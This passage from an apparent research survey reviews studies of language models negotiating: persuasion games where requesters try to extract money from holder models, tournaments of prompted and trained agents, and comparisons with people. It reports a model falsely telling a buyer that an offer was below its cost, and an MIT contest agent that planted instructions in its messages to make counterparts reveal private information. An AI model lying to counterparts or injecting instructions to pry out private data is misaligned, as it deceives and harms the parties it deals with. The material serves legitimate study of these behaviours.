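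The kind of requester seems to matter much less than the kind of holder. But every holder had instructions to keep the money, so part of the 47% may reflect how strictly each model follows instructions rather than how well it resists persuasion.

### Small requests, proof and refusal

Sakhawat and Sadab found that requesters took 61% of the money in games with three or more separate gifts, compared with 22% in games where they made a single request. The researchers liken this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which granting a small favour makes people more willing to grant a larger one.

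The comparison is partly circular, because the paper identifies the successful incremental strategy by the gifts the holder made, so a requester that asked ten times and got nothing does not count as incremental. The size of the first gift is also evidence against a foot-in-the-door effect. In the games that Sadab and colleagues ran, holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give everything only 4% of the time, while those that began with $25 to $50 did so 80% of the time. A small first gift looks more like a sign of a careful holder than a step toward larger gifts. In both studies the early turns mattered most, and in AREG a holder that had given nothing by the fifth turn had less than a 4% chance of giving later.

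Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim (2026) found in *AREG* that requests for proof or credentials correlated with successful defence (0.38), while explicit refusals such as "I will not" correlated weakly with failure (−0.14). They sum this up as "verification beats refusal" in their slides for an ICML workshop. Their explanation is that a flat refusal invites another argument on the requester's terms, whereas a request for proof delays the decision until the requester provides it. The requester can send only text in this game and so can never provide proof, which means that asking for it works as a refusal that doesn't have to be repeated.

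These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. A holder that has already given money and is being pressed for more has more reason to say no.

Sadab and colleagues found that the more often a holder refused the opening request, the less it lost overall, with a rank correlation of −0.73. This is compatible with the slogan, though it seems to contradict it, because the study counts any first turn without a gift as a refusal, even if the holder asks for a charity's registration number. Giving nothing at the start protects the money, and asking for proof is one polite way to avoid giving.

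Training can easily instill or remove this habit. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues that contained almost no refusals, and the share it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%. Training a smaller Qwen model to imitate two holders that never lost cut its losses from 95% to 1%.

### Belief, surrender and arithmetic

A model that accepts a bad deal after hearing a lie may have believed the lie, given in without believing it, or lost track of its own limit. These failures need different remedies, but most experiments don't distinguish between them. In AREG, for example, a holder that donates $40 to an invented charity may have believed the charity was real, or may have only given in to repeated requests.

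Testing whether a model believes a claim requires asking for its view before and after it hears the claim. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) do this outside bargaining by measuring how persuasive conversation changes what six models state as fact. TERMS-Bench already has models estimate the counterpart's limit in every round, so it could test belief this way in a price negotiation if its scripts included false claims. The credulity scores in *Used Car Salesbots?* are a poor substitute because they rate how trusting a party sounds, and the parties that sounded mildly trusting got the better price.

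Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, recorded a negotiation in which a seller's false claim entered the buyer's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 was selling GPT-5.1 an item that cost Sonnet 22.40 and was worth 26.60 to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 offered 25. Sonnet worked out privately that this would earn it 2.60, then replied that 25 was below its cost. GPT-5.1 concluded in its private notes that the cost was "likely somewhat above 25", and it raised its offer to 26. Sonnet rejected that too, so both got nothing. The buyer apparently believed the lie but never offered more than the item was worth to it. The seller lost more than the buyer did, since a deal at 26 would have given it 3.60 of the 4.20 available. This is only one conversation, and GPT-5.1 might have raised its offer anyway.

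To study giving way separately from being deceived, an experimenter can tell the model the other side's true limit in advance. The informed parties in *Used Car Salesbots?* knew exactly what the other side could afford and still conceded more to an uninformed opponent than to an informed one. The hostile messages in TERMS-Bench also seem to have led strong models to accept slightly worse prices, but this effect is harder to classify because those models did not know the other side's limit.

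Giving way is sometimes the right choice. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of models bargain when both knew the buyer's and seller's values. With only one offer and one reply allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they replied. The replying sellers were right to accept so little, because rejecting the offer would have left them with nothing.

The easiest failure to detect is accepting a deal beyond one's own limit, because nothing the other side claims can justify it. Early models did this quite often. In one of the ultimatum games that Bianchi and colleagues ran, Claude 2.1 accepted a trade that required it to hand over $10, although it had no money. Such failures are now rarer and stranger. Erdogan and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 270 negotiations with a copy of itself. In 11 of those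 13, it wrote in its reasoning that it should reject the price. One buyer with a limit of 41.40 calculated a loss of 13.60 in its notes and ended them with "reject instead", but it still accepted a price of 55, and the software blocked the trade.

No counterpart had persuaded the model to do this. It may have committed to an answer before finishing the calculation, and all the models were running at low reasoning effort. None of the 13 cases occurred when Sonnet could see both values. A program that checks each acceptance against the limit would prevent every such failure, but not false beliefs or needless concessions within the limit.

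*Used Car Salesbots?* shows that buyers can lose money without believing false claims. When the CISPO-trained seller knew both limits and the buyer did not, the average price in closed deals was slightly above the buyer's own limit, so the untrained buyers lost money. Yet the judge found them no more credulous than before. The GRPO-trained seller made buyers more credulous, by 0.46 points, but took less money from them. When the researchers removed all the messages, the average price with the CISPO seller stayed just above the buyer's limit, although far fewer talks ended in a deal. Those buyers had failed to check a high price against their own limit, since there were no messages left to mislead them.

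### When distrust costs a deal

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the theory that such statements can carry information if the parties' interests are close enough. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) explains that, in theory, rational parties with conflicting interests will exchange messages that carry no information. In practice, some people trust biased messages too much and others discount them too heavily.

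Models often discount these tactics as well. In AREG, appeals to authority were associated with slightly smaller gifts, and GPT-5.2 gave away only 4% of its money on average. In nearly half of the games that Sadab and colleagues ran, the holder gave nothing. Some models also challenge specific claims. In one trade that Erdogan and colleagues describe, GPT-5.1 called its counter-offer "more balanced" although the offer raised its own share of the gains from 27% to 93%. Its counterpart, another copy of GPT-5.1, objected and got a fairer deal. In another trade, Gemini disputed GPT-5.1's claim that no beneficial trade existed, and the two then found the best available trade.

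AREG cannot measure excessive scepticism. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so a holder that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The small model that learned to refuse might also refuse a supplier with a good offer, but Sadab and colleagues did not test this.

Distrust is most harmful when the zone of possible agreement is narrow. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 26.60 and has offered 25, and the seller truthfully replies that this is below its cost of 25.50. A buyer that treats the reply as a bluff and holds firm loses the deal. If the seller's cost were 10, holding firm would just have won the buyer a better price. An honest seller and a lying one can write the same sentence, so verified information helps the buyer much more than better judgement of tone. Erdogan and colleagues compared negotiations in which models knew only whether a profitable price existed with ones in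 which they saw both sides' values. They scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 100 for an equal split. When little surplus was available, seeing the exact values raised the average score for all six pairings of different models, by 8 to 78 points.

Talk can partly replace information about a counterpart's preferences when the parties have something to trade. In a two-resource exchange where GPT-5.1 knew nothing about those preferences, extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised the total gains by 31 percentage points. When it already had exact values, the longer conversation added only 3 points. Some of the improvement must come from more chances to make offers. But offers also reveal preferences, and a negotiator can test them without trusting the counterpart, because a counterpart that makes a misleading offer risks having it accepted.

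## Tournaments against opponents that others designed

The counterparts in the earlier experiments mostly followed scripts or instructions that the researchers had written, often to test for a weakness they already suspected. In an open tournament, other people design the opponents, so each agent faces strategies its designer did not foresee. But an agent's score then depends on who else entered.

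### A competition in writing prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. The results were later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in these instructions. The organisers also told each agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, because in pilot tests this made the model follow the entrant's advice more closely.

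Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table, a case the entrants had not seen. After feedback and more practice, 197 agents played the final round, which covered the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in its round twice per case, once in each role, which made 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

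In the price talks, an agent was scored on how much it improved on an outside offer, such as a shop's price for the same item, and a failed negotiation scored zero. The contracts covered several issues and were worth up to 3,500 points to each side. If the two sides didn't agree on a contract, each still got 500 points.

GPT-4.5 read each entrant's prompt and rated it from 0 to 100 on two scales. Warmth covered friendliness, empathy and understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance covered firmness and pressing one's own interests, including tactics such as setting anchors. A prompt could score high on both. A researcher independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 would be perfect. The scores measure what the entrants asked for, and the agents did not always do it.

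### Warm agents closed more deals on worse terms

The table shows how much an agent's own result changed, on average, with 50 extra points of warmth or dominance, according to the published regressions. Figures in brackets could be due to chance.

| Case | Deals closed | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, closed deals | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, closed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 | (−$1) | (+$0.50) |
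| Used chair | 68% | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points | (+26 points) | +28 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points | (−17 points) | (+10 points) |

The average agent earned about $37 negotiating on the table, $28 on the chair, 1,634 points on the employment contract and 1,900 points on the rental.

Warm agents did better because they reached more deals, although the deals were usually a little worse for them. The published averages imply that a rental deal was worth about 2,700 points to each side, compared with 500 for no deal, so reaching a deal mattered far more than its exact terms. Warm agents also created more joint value across all the contract talks, but among the talks that ended in a contract, warmth made no measurable difference to joint value.

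The paper's evidence on dominance is weaker than its summary suggests. Dominant agents claimed more money for the chair but not for the table. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominance raises the risk of failure, yet an agent's own dominance was not significantly related to whether it reached a deal in any of the four cases. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations often ended without a deal. That link may have little to do with style, since talks also run long when the two sides are far apart.

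The same problem affects the finding that gratitude and positive language were associated with success. An agent that has just agreed on a price has a reason to say thank you, so some of the politeness may result from the deal.

Warmth and dominance together explain at most about 1% of the variation in what agents earned from individual negotiations. The entrants also chose their own prompts, and someone who asks for a friendly agent may ask for a flexible one too. To isolate the effect of warmth, an experimenter would have to add friendly phrasing to a fixed bargaining strategy.

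The organisers also scored the impression each agent left by having its counterpart fill in a questionnaire about fairness, satisfaction and the relationship. In a separate study, a model's ratings of this kind correlated at 0.58 with those of the human negotiators it was imitating. In the competition, the ratings mostly depended on whether the two sides reached a deal. When they did, the rating was close to 5.7 whatever the agent's style, and a 50-point increase in warmth changed it by at most 0.02.

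According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (2026), many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. After seeing their first results, the 157 people who entered both rounds wrote second prompts that were colder and more dominant on average, which suggests they had become more confident in this assumption.

Vaccaro and colleagues present the success of warmth as support for Robert Axelrod's finding, from his repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments of the 1980s, that "nice" strategies win, but the similarity is mostly in the wording. Axelrod called a strategy nice if it was never the first to betray, and such strategies succeeded because the same players met repeatedly. The MIT agents had no memory of earlier meetings and no future ones to consider.

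### A weak model behind every agent

The choice of GPT-4o-mini probably matters a great deal, because that model often walked away from good deals in TERMS-Bench. A friendly prompt may have corrected that tendency. If so, warmth would do less for a model that rarely walks away from good deals.

One published transcript shows how loosely the agents reasoned. An entry called Mr. Nice Guy, rated 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, asked $100 for the chair. The buyer replied that a local shop had a similar one for $120 and proposed a price closer to that, in effect offering to pay more. Mr. Nice Guy thanked the buyer, suggested "meeting in the middle" at $90, and eventually sold for $80.

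### Preparation and concealment

Some entrants used tactics that have no close equivalent in negotiations between people. One of the agents that claimed the most value planted instructions in its messages to make counterparts disclose private information. But it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall ranking.

The agent that earned the most points on the contracts used a more ordinary method. Its prompt required it to write down, before the talks, the purpose of its role, the value of each term, its walk-away point, what the other side probably wanted and which of several strategies suited the case. It also had to keep these notes out of its messages. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and second of all agents for the impression it left.

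A person can prepare in the same way, but rarely does so completely. GPT-4o-mini did not work through a problem before answering unless its instructions told it to, and the counterpart could see anything it wrote in a message, so hiding its working was a real advantage. Reasoning models now keep their working separate from their replies by default, so an entrant would probably gain less today from asking for hidden working. The evidence that preparation helps comes from one successful entry, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not test the tactic on its own.

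### Turning a results table into a game

A league table gives every entrant's opponents equal weight, so if fifty people submit nearly the same agent, the winner is whichever entrant does best against that agent. Empirical game theory addresses this by treating the choice of agent as a move in a larger game, called a meta-game. Each owner picks an agent, the agents negotiate, and their average results become the payoffs.

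Suppose two agents are dividing items worth 100 points. Two accommodating agents split the points evenly. A tough agent gets 70 against an accommodating one. Two tough agents usually fail to agree and average 10 each.

| Payoff to the row agent | Against accommodating | Against tough |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 50 | 30 |
| Tough | 70 | 10 |

In a pool that is 80% accommodating, the tough agent averages 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 10 = 58, and the accommodating agent averages 46. In a pool that is 80% tough, the accommodating agent averages 34 and the tough agent 22. When half of the pool is tough, both average 40. No owner can then gain by switching, so the even mixture is an equilibrium of the meta-game.

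Regret measures how much an owner loses by not switching agents. If every agent is accommodating, each earns 50 but could earn 70 by turning tough, so the regret is 20. In the even mixture, regret is zero. A third agent that averaged 34 against this mixture would have a regret of 6, so an owner would have no reason to choose it, even if it had done well in another pool.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, from a 2025 workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference) applied this method to the division of items that each side values differently. The pool contained nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple programmed strategies. Because the payoffs are averages over a limited number of negotiations, the researchers estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling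 the recorded results. Besides regret, they measured the total value of the divisions and whether either side would have preferred the other's share.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best balance of total value and fairness, and were the least exploitable. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Several agents would have looked safer if they had faced only other language models, which seldom refuse to make any concessions.

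An agent can earn less than a rigid opponent and still have played well. In the example above, the best reply to the tough agent is to accommodate it and take 30. Regret is a fairer measure than the split of the items because it compares an agent's payoff with what the best available reply would have earned.

Smithline and colleagues also varied how much strategic advice the prompts contained, and each increase reduced the number of blatant mistakes. This is consistent with the gains from written advice in TERMS-Bench. The result is modest, because a model that avoids obvious errors can still lack a good response to an opponent that refuses to make concessions. The differences between companies are unlikely to have lasted. The later Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came first in TERMS-Bench.

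An equilibrium of this kind accounts only for the strategies included in the table. If a new strategy earned more than 40 against the even mixture, the equilibrium would no longer hold, and the researchers would have to run more negotiations and solve the game again.

### A freight market with nine engines

de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, built a tournament in which agents also compete with others on their own side. Shippers need goods moved and carriers move them. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at once over a single price, with six turns each. Nobody can retract a concession, and an illegal move forfeits that negotiation.

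A matching procedure then decides which of the agreed deals go ahead. Shippers prefer the cheapest carrier that agreed with them, and carriers prefer the shipper that pays the most. The matching is stable, meaning that no shipper and carrier would both prefer each other to the partners they got. An agent can therefore negotiate an excellent price and still remain unmatched.

The nine programs, or engines, represent five approaches. Two follow fixed rules for opening and conceding. One samples possible limits for the counterpart and tests several offers against them. Two choose the price with the best expected result:

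expected result = P(accept) × value of the price + (1 − P(accept)) × value of continuing

The better-informed of these two, OPT2, also fits a line to the counterpart's past offers to predict its next one. Another two engines learned by imitating OPT2, and the last two, RL and RL2, learned by reinforcement. RL trained in isolated negotiations, while RL2 trained with rivals that could take its business.

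The researchers ran the market with nine agents on each side, then with two carriers missing, then with two shippers missing. They rotated the missing pair through all 36 combinations. The table shows selected carriers' average margin, in dollars above the route's reference price, and the share of days on which they got business. Days without business count as a margin of zero.

| Carrier engine | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
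|---|---|---|---|
| ML2, imitates OPT2 | $99 (79%) | $112 (84%) | $65 (62%) |
| RL, trained alone | $90 (62%) | $142 (84%) | $41 (16%) |
| OPT2, optimiser | $84 (80%) | $114 (91%) | $64 (69%) |
| OPT, simpler optimiser | $80 (79%) | $79 (87%) | $75 (76%) |
| IS, search | $71 (69%) | $115 (82%) | $31 (23%) |
| RL2, trained with rivals | $29 (92%) | $36 (93%) | $36 (92%) |
| R, fixed rules | −$46 (93%) | −$19 (93%) | −$62 (94%) |

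The top four in the balanced market were statistically tied. RL beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but it fell to fifth when shippers were scarce, getting business on only 16% of days.

RL had learned to hold out for high prices. That works when shippers have few alternatives, but with nine carriers and seven shippers, at least two carriers must go unmatched, and the most expensive are left out first. RL had a lower match rate than RL2, which nearly always found business, but its few deals were so profitable that it earned more.

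RL2 had the opposite weakness. It had learned from practice against rivals to get chosen but not to ask for much. As a shipper, it lost to all eight rivals in two of the three markets. In one trace, it opened at about 94% of the highest price it could pay, and the carrier accepted at once. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and deployment. An input describing the agent's other negotiations stayed at a neutral value throughout training, so RL2 never learned to use it, and the researchers kept it fixed in the tournament.

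### Nine language models in the same market

The researchers then tested nine open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in a smaller version of the market. Each model joined the engines ML2, OPT2 and R on one side, and four engines played the other side. The models exchanged only offers and decisions, not messages, and played 40 days in each role.

| Negotiator | Carrier: days with business | Carrier: average margin | Shipper: days with business | Shipper: average profit |
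|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | −$18 | 50% | $3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80% | −$64 | 97% | $463 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 90% | −$65 | 95% | $380 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | −$136 | 60% | $407 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97% | −$88 | 100% | $585 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −$113 | 100% | $549 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | +$25 | 97% | $1,264 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 3% | $0 | 3% | $4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | −$21 | 100% | $909 |
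| ML2 | 100% | +$69 | 99% | $1,118 |
| OPT2 | 100% | +$64 | 100% | $1,149 |
| R | 100% | −$61 | 100% | $1,163 |

Comparing each language model with its three rivals in both roles gives 54 results. The models lost 42, won 4 and were statistically level in 8. They lost 32 of the 36 against OPT2 and ML2. All four wins were against R, in the carrier role.

Two of those four wins mean little. R lost money as a carrier, so a model that made no deals and scored zero still beat it. Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek-R1 70B won largely this way. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B beat R by making deals.

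R was also weak only as a carrier; as a shipper it was about as good as the other engines. Eight of the ten losses to R came when it was the shipper, so the paper's description of R as the weakest engine makes those losses look worse than they were.

The small models gave away a lot of money. A carrier's lowest legal price is 7.5% below the route's reference price, or about $143 below it on an average route. As a carrier, Qwen2.5 7B lost $136 a day, so it probably sold close to the lowest legal price almost every time. As shippers, the three smallest-tier models and the three in the 7 to 8 billion range earned at least $500 less than any of the engines. Carriers' legal asking prices span only about $285 on an average route, so when these models made deals, they must often have offered more than any carrier could have asked.

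Some losses came from slow responses or formatting errors rather than bargaining. DeepSeek-R1 70B got business on one day in forty because it ran on the researchers' single graphics card and took longer than the 90-second limit to answer. DeepSeek-R1 7B forfeited one negotiation by trying three times in a row to accept a deal while also naming a price, which the format did not allow.

Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with the highest average shipper profit of all twelve negotiators, although its lead over each rival could be due to chance. Because only one model of that size performed so well, the results are poor evidence that performance improves smoothly with scale.

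The language models were small to medium open models from 2024 and early 2025, far behind the leading models of November 2026, when the paper appeared. The engines also had the advantage of being designed for this market, and ML2 had learned from OPT2's negotiations against the same kinds of engine it faced in the tournament. The language models had to work from the rules, their limits and the offers so far. The tournament therefore shows that a specialised program can beat a modest general model in the market the program was built for, but not how a frontier model would do there.

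### How the pool decides whether toughness pays

Vaccaro and colleagues report that their rankings stabilized after about 200 negotiations per agent. Luck therefore doesn't explain the order within their pool, but it could change in a different pool of agents.

Their own regressions show how much the pool of opponents matters. On the rental contract, meeting a counterpart that was 50 points warmer raised an agent's score by about 325 points, while being 50 points warmer itself raised it by about 230. In closed deals, a warm agent lost 88 points and its counterpart gained 84. Warmth helped to close the deal but left the warm agent with a smaller share of the proceeds. It did not charm these agents into conceding, as warm words may have done in TERMS-Bench.

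By a rough calculation, the extra warmth is worthwhile only if it saves at least about four deals in every hundred. Adding 50 points of warmth loses about 90 points per closed rental deal, while each deal saved from failure is worth about 2,200. Warmth easily met that threshold in the MIT pool, where more than a third of the rental talks failed. In a pool like the recent models in TERMS-Bench, which closed nearly every possible deal, too few failures would be left to prevent, and the same warm prompt would probably lose more points than it gained.

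The regressions cannot show whether warmth works better against some opponents than others, because they add up the effects of the two agents' styles without testing combinations. Since all 197 agents met one another, the data could be used for a meta-game analysis, like the one for item division, to find which prompts still do well once owners stop using the weak ones.

A negotiator's results depend on its opponents' strength as well as their style. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 matches with over 30 models in three new negotiation games. More capable agents increased the joint gains but also took more from weaker counterparts. A strong model's average share across the pool therefore overstates the share it would get against equally strong opponents.

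Designers can also win by exploiting patterns in the test cases. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues report that a strategy called MiCRO, which neither learns nor models its opponent, outperformed the strongest agents from four editions of a long-running competition for automated negotiators. It did so by taking advantage of regularities in how the organisers built the bargaining problems. Facing an unfamiliar opponent is therefore a weaker test when the problems are predictable.

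## Comparisons with people: a new chip-trading game and business-school cases

Tournaments that rank agents against one another do not show how the agents compare with people. Two studies published in 2026 put people and general-purpose models into the same negotiations, without training the models for the task. Some models did about as well as the people but reached those results differently, and some of the comparisons favoured one side.

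### Trading chips in nine turns

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a three-player chip-trading game for *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Each game has two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with 10 chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has their own value for each of the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00 per chip. Players know this range but not one another's values.

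The three players take turns proposing trades until each has made three proposals. A proposal offers some chips of one colour for some of another. The other two players accept or decline at the same time, and if both accept, the software picks one of them at random to make the trade. Players can't send messages, but everyone sees the chips each player holds and the history of proposals. A player's payout is the increase in the value of its chips.

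Suppose Ann values a blue chip at $0.20, Ben values it at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. Ann offers 10 blue chips for 10 green ones. If Ben accepts, Ann gives up $2.00 and receives $5.00, a gain of $3.00. Ben gives up $5.00 and receives $9.00, a gain of $4.00.

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people online and paid them according to their results. The participants played 144 games in groups of three. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program the researchers call a Bayesian agent then played from the same starting positions. The program keeps a list of the values the other players might have and removes those that contradict their answers. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, allowing for the chance that nobody accepts, and it accepts any trade that leaves it better off.

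People played only with other people, and each kind of agent played only with its own kind. The table compares each group's total gain with the largest total gain possible from redistributing the chips without leaving any player worse off than at the start. The last two columns describe accepted trades in the three-colour game.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours | Proposer's average gain | Chips given per chip received (median) |
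|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian agent | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 | 0.9 |

GPT-4o's totals were not significantly different from people's in any of the three versions. Gemini's were lower, although the difference could be due to chance in the two-colour game. Prompting the model to draft three proposals and then choose one helped little.

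### Equal totals from different trades

The totals don't show how players divided the gains. If Ann had asked for only 6 green chips, she would have gained $1.00 and Ben $6.00, but the total would still have been $7.00. GPT-4o tended to make cautious offers like this, giving away more chips than it asked for, and the other copies of GPT-4o mostly accepted. People asked for more, usually proposing to trade equal numbers of chips, and were refused more often. The Bayesian agents asked for the most, and the other players often refused.

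Cautious offers can also reduce the total. If Ann offers 10 blue chips for 6 green, anyone who values blue chips above $0.30 each gains by accepting. If a third player, Cara, values them at $0.35 and the random draw picks her instead of Ben, the trade creates only $1.50. Cara would have had no reason to accept Ann's bolder request for 10 green chips. A later trade could move the blue chips to Ben, but it would use another of the nine turns.

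Some of the models' generosity was probably bad arithmetic. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of $0.31 on its accepted proposals, although it was instructed never to propose a trade at a loss. People were less likely to make this mistake because their screen showed what their chips would be worth after a proposed trade. In the published prompts, models are given this figure only when deciding whether to accept a trade, not when proposing one. A calculator might therefore have removed part of the difference between models and people.

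The Bayesian agent had an even larger advantage. It assumes that other players accept any trade that benefits them, which is true in a group of its own copies. It might do worse against people, who often reject lopsided offers. Its results show that much better play is possible in this game, but they don't show that its aggressive offers would work on people or language models.

Qian and colleagues also checked whether a better opportunity came after each decision. In one game, a player gave 9 red chips for 9 blue and gained $1.80. On the next turn someone offered 10 blue for 10 red, which would have been worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. The researchers call this forced regret, and it was common among the GPT-4o agents, which committed their chips early. However, the player could not have known a better offer was coming, so taking the $1.80 was reasonable. The analysis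 also leaves out trades made at a loss, which were the models' clearest mistakes.

The researchers interpret people's one-for-one offers as a sign of fairness. Many participants said they wanted to be fair, and people also settled in the middle in the house-sale records that Shah and colleagues used. But the two sides seldom gain equally from trading equal numbers of chips, and one-for-one is the easiest offer to work out. Participants reported about the same mental effort with four colours as with two, which suggests they relied on a simple rule. Two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, offered exactly one chip for one chip in about 90% of their proposals. They rarely lost money this way, but such small trades waste most of the nine turns, and their groups earned much less than people or GPT-4o did.

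The researchers warn that more demanding opponents could exploit cautious models. That is plausible, since small models gave away a lot of money in the freight market, but no group in this study mixed models with people or with the Bayesian agent. GPT-4o's total is therefore a poor guide to what it would earn in a mixed group.

### Business-school cases

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) put models directly against people in cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. In each case, two parties talk freely for up to six rounds. Each party has private payoffs and a private outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail.

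| Case | Subject | Who negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer with several terms | Pairs of students; pairs of copies of one model |
| Hire Talent | A similar job offer | Different models; students and GPT-5 |
| IP License | An upfront fee and a bonus | Different models |
| Service Quote | A contractor's price for a job | Different models |
| Main Street | The price of a small property | Students and GPT-5 |
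| Site Purchase | A land sale with no acceptable deal | Copies of one model, as a screening test |

In the licensing case, an inventor believes that regulators will probably approve an invention, but the firm buying the licence doubts it. If the inventor puts the chance at 60% and the firm at 10%, a promised bonus of $1 million on approval is worth $600,000 to the inventor but costs the firm only $100,000 in expectation. Both sides should therefore prefer a large bonus and a small upfront fee.

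Zhu and colleagues narrowed 326 models to 13. To pass the screening, a model had to walk away from the impossible land sale in every run and complete a job negotiation without accepting less than its outside option. This screening partly explains the later finding that most models respect their outside options.

Each model played with and without a scaffold of extra instructions and processing steps. One part tracks the talks and estimates what the other side wants, and another sets goals and tactics for the next round.

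### Whom the scaffold helped

In SnyderMed, 23 pairs of students reached deals worth an average of 87.4% of the maximum joint gain. The table gives the same measure for selected models negotiating with copies of themselves. The figures in brackets show how many of 20 attempts ended in a verified deal, and the averages cover only those deals.

| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
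| GPT-5 | 96.0% (19) | 97.0% (19) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% (20) | 94.8% (18) |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% (19) | 96.2% (15) |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% (18) | 89.5% (16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% (19) | 90.3% (20) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% (20) | 86.0% (12) |

Without the scaffold, three of the 13 models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. With it, five did better and none did significantly worse. Six models improved significantly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not, but they had little room to improve.

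Some of these gains disappear if each missing deal counts as zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached better deals with the scaffold, but it had only 12 verified deals instead of 20, so its average falls from 75% to 52%. Grok 3's average falls from 81% to 72%, while Claude Opus 4.5's still rises from 76% to 90%. A missing deal may reflect a badly formatted contract rather than failed talks, but a user would still need a usable contract.

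### Ranking models when both sides gain

When different models met, the researchers scored each by its share of the joint gain. Ordinary ranking systems record only who won, so they treat 51% and 95% as the same result. Zhu and colleagues instead estimated each model's skill from the size of its shares:

expected share = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *x* is the difference between the two models' skills, plus adjustments for who spoke first and for the role each model played. The formula predicts the average. A Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, describes the spread around that average, and the spread can differ between cases.

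GPT-5 came first without the scaffold, with an estimated skill of 0.222. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference model, has a skill of 0 by definition. GPT-5 should therefore get about 55.5% against it if neither model has an advantage from its role or the speaking order. Against the lowest-ranked model, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, GPT-5 should get 64%.

Adjusting for role can be just as important. In Service Quote, one of the two roles was worth about 62% to a model facing an equally skilled opponent. Speaking first was a slight disadvantage in the pooled results, worth about 47%. This is consistent with the evidence that high opening prices help, because the first speaker doesn't have to name a price.

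The ranking is uncertain in the middle, where most of the estimates overlap. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks fourth by estimated skill but only ninth by average share, while Gemini 3 Pro ranks seventh by skill and third by share. The formula gives less weight to Hire Talent, where results vary most, and that was one of Gemini 3 Pro's best cases. The formula's predictions for negotiations that were not used to fit it were off by about 14 percentage points on average. That error is smaller than those of the alternatives the researchers tried, but it still makes the ranking a weak guide to any single negotiation.

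The best model also depended on the type of case. Without the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the cases with several terms but eleventh in Service Quote. GPT-5 was far ahead in Service Quote but eighth in the licensing case, where it rose to second when every model had the scaffold. With the scaffold, ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh in the cases with several terms but stayed last when price was the only term. The scaffold thus helped some models most when they had to consider several terms together.

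### Students against GPT-5

GPT-5 negotiated against students who had just finished an MBA negotiation course. In Main Street, the students were selling a property and GPT-5 was buying it. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gain in a sample of 68 sessions, balanced for speaking order and use of the scaffold. With or without the scaffold, it did significantly better than the students, and the scaffold made no reliable difference.

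However, the students were always the sellers in Main Street. In Service Quote, another negotiation over a single price, the roles were unequal enough to produce a 62–38 split between equally skilled models. If the buyer in Main Street had a similar advantage, the role alone could account for GPT-5's lead. The two cases may differ, but separating GPT-5's skill from its role would require some sessions in which the students buy.

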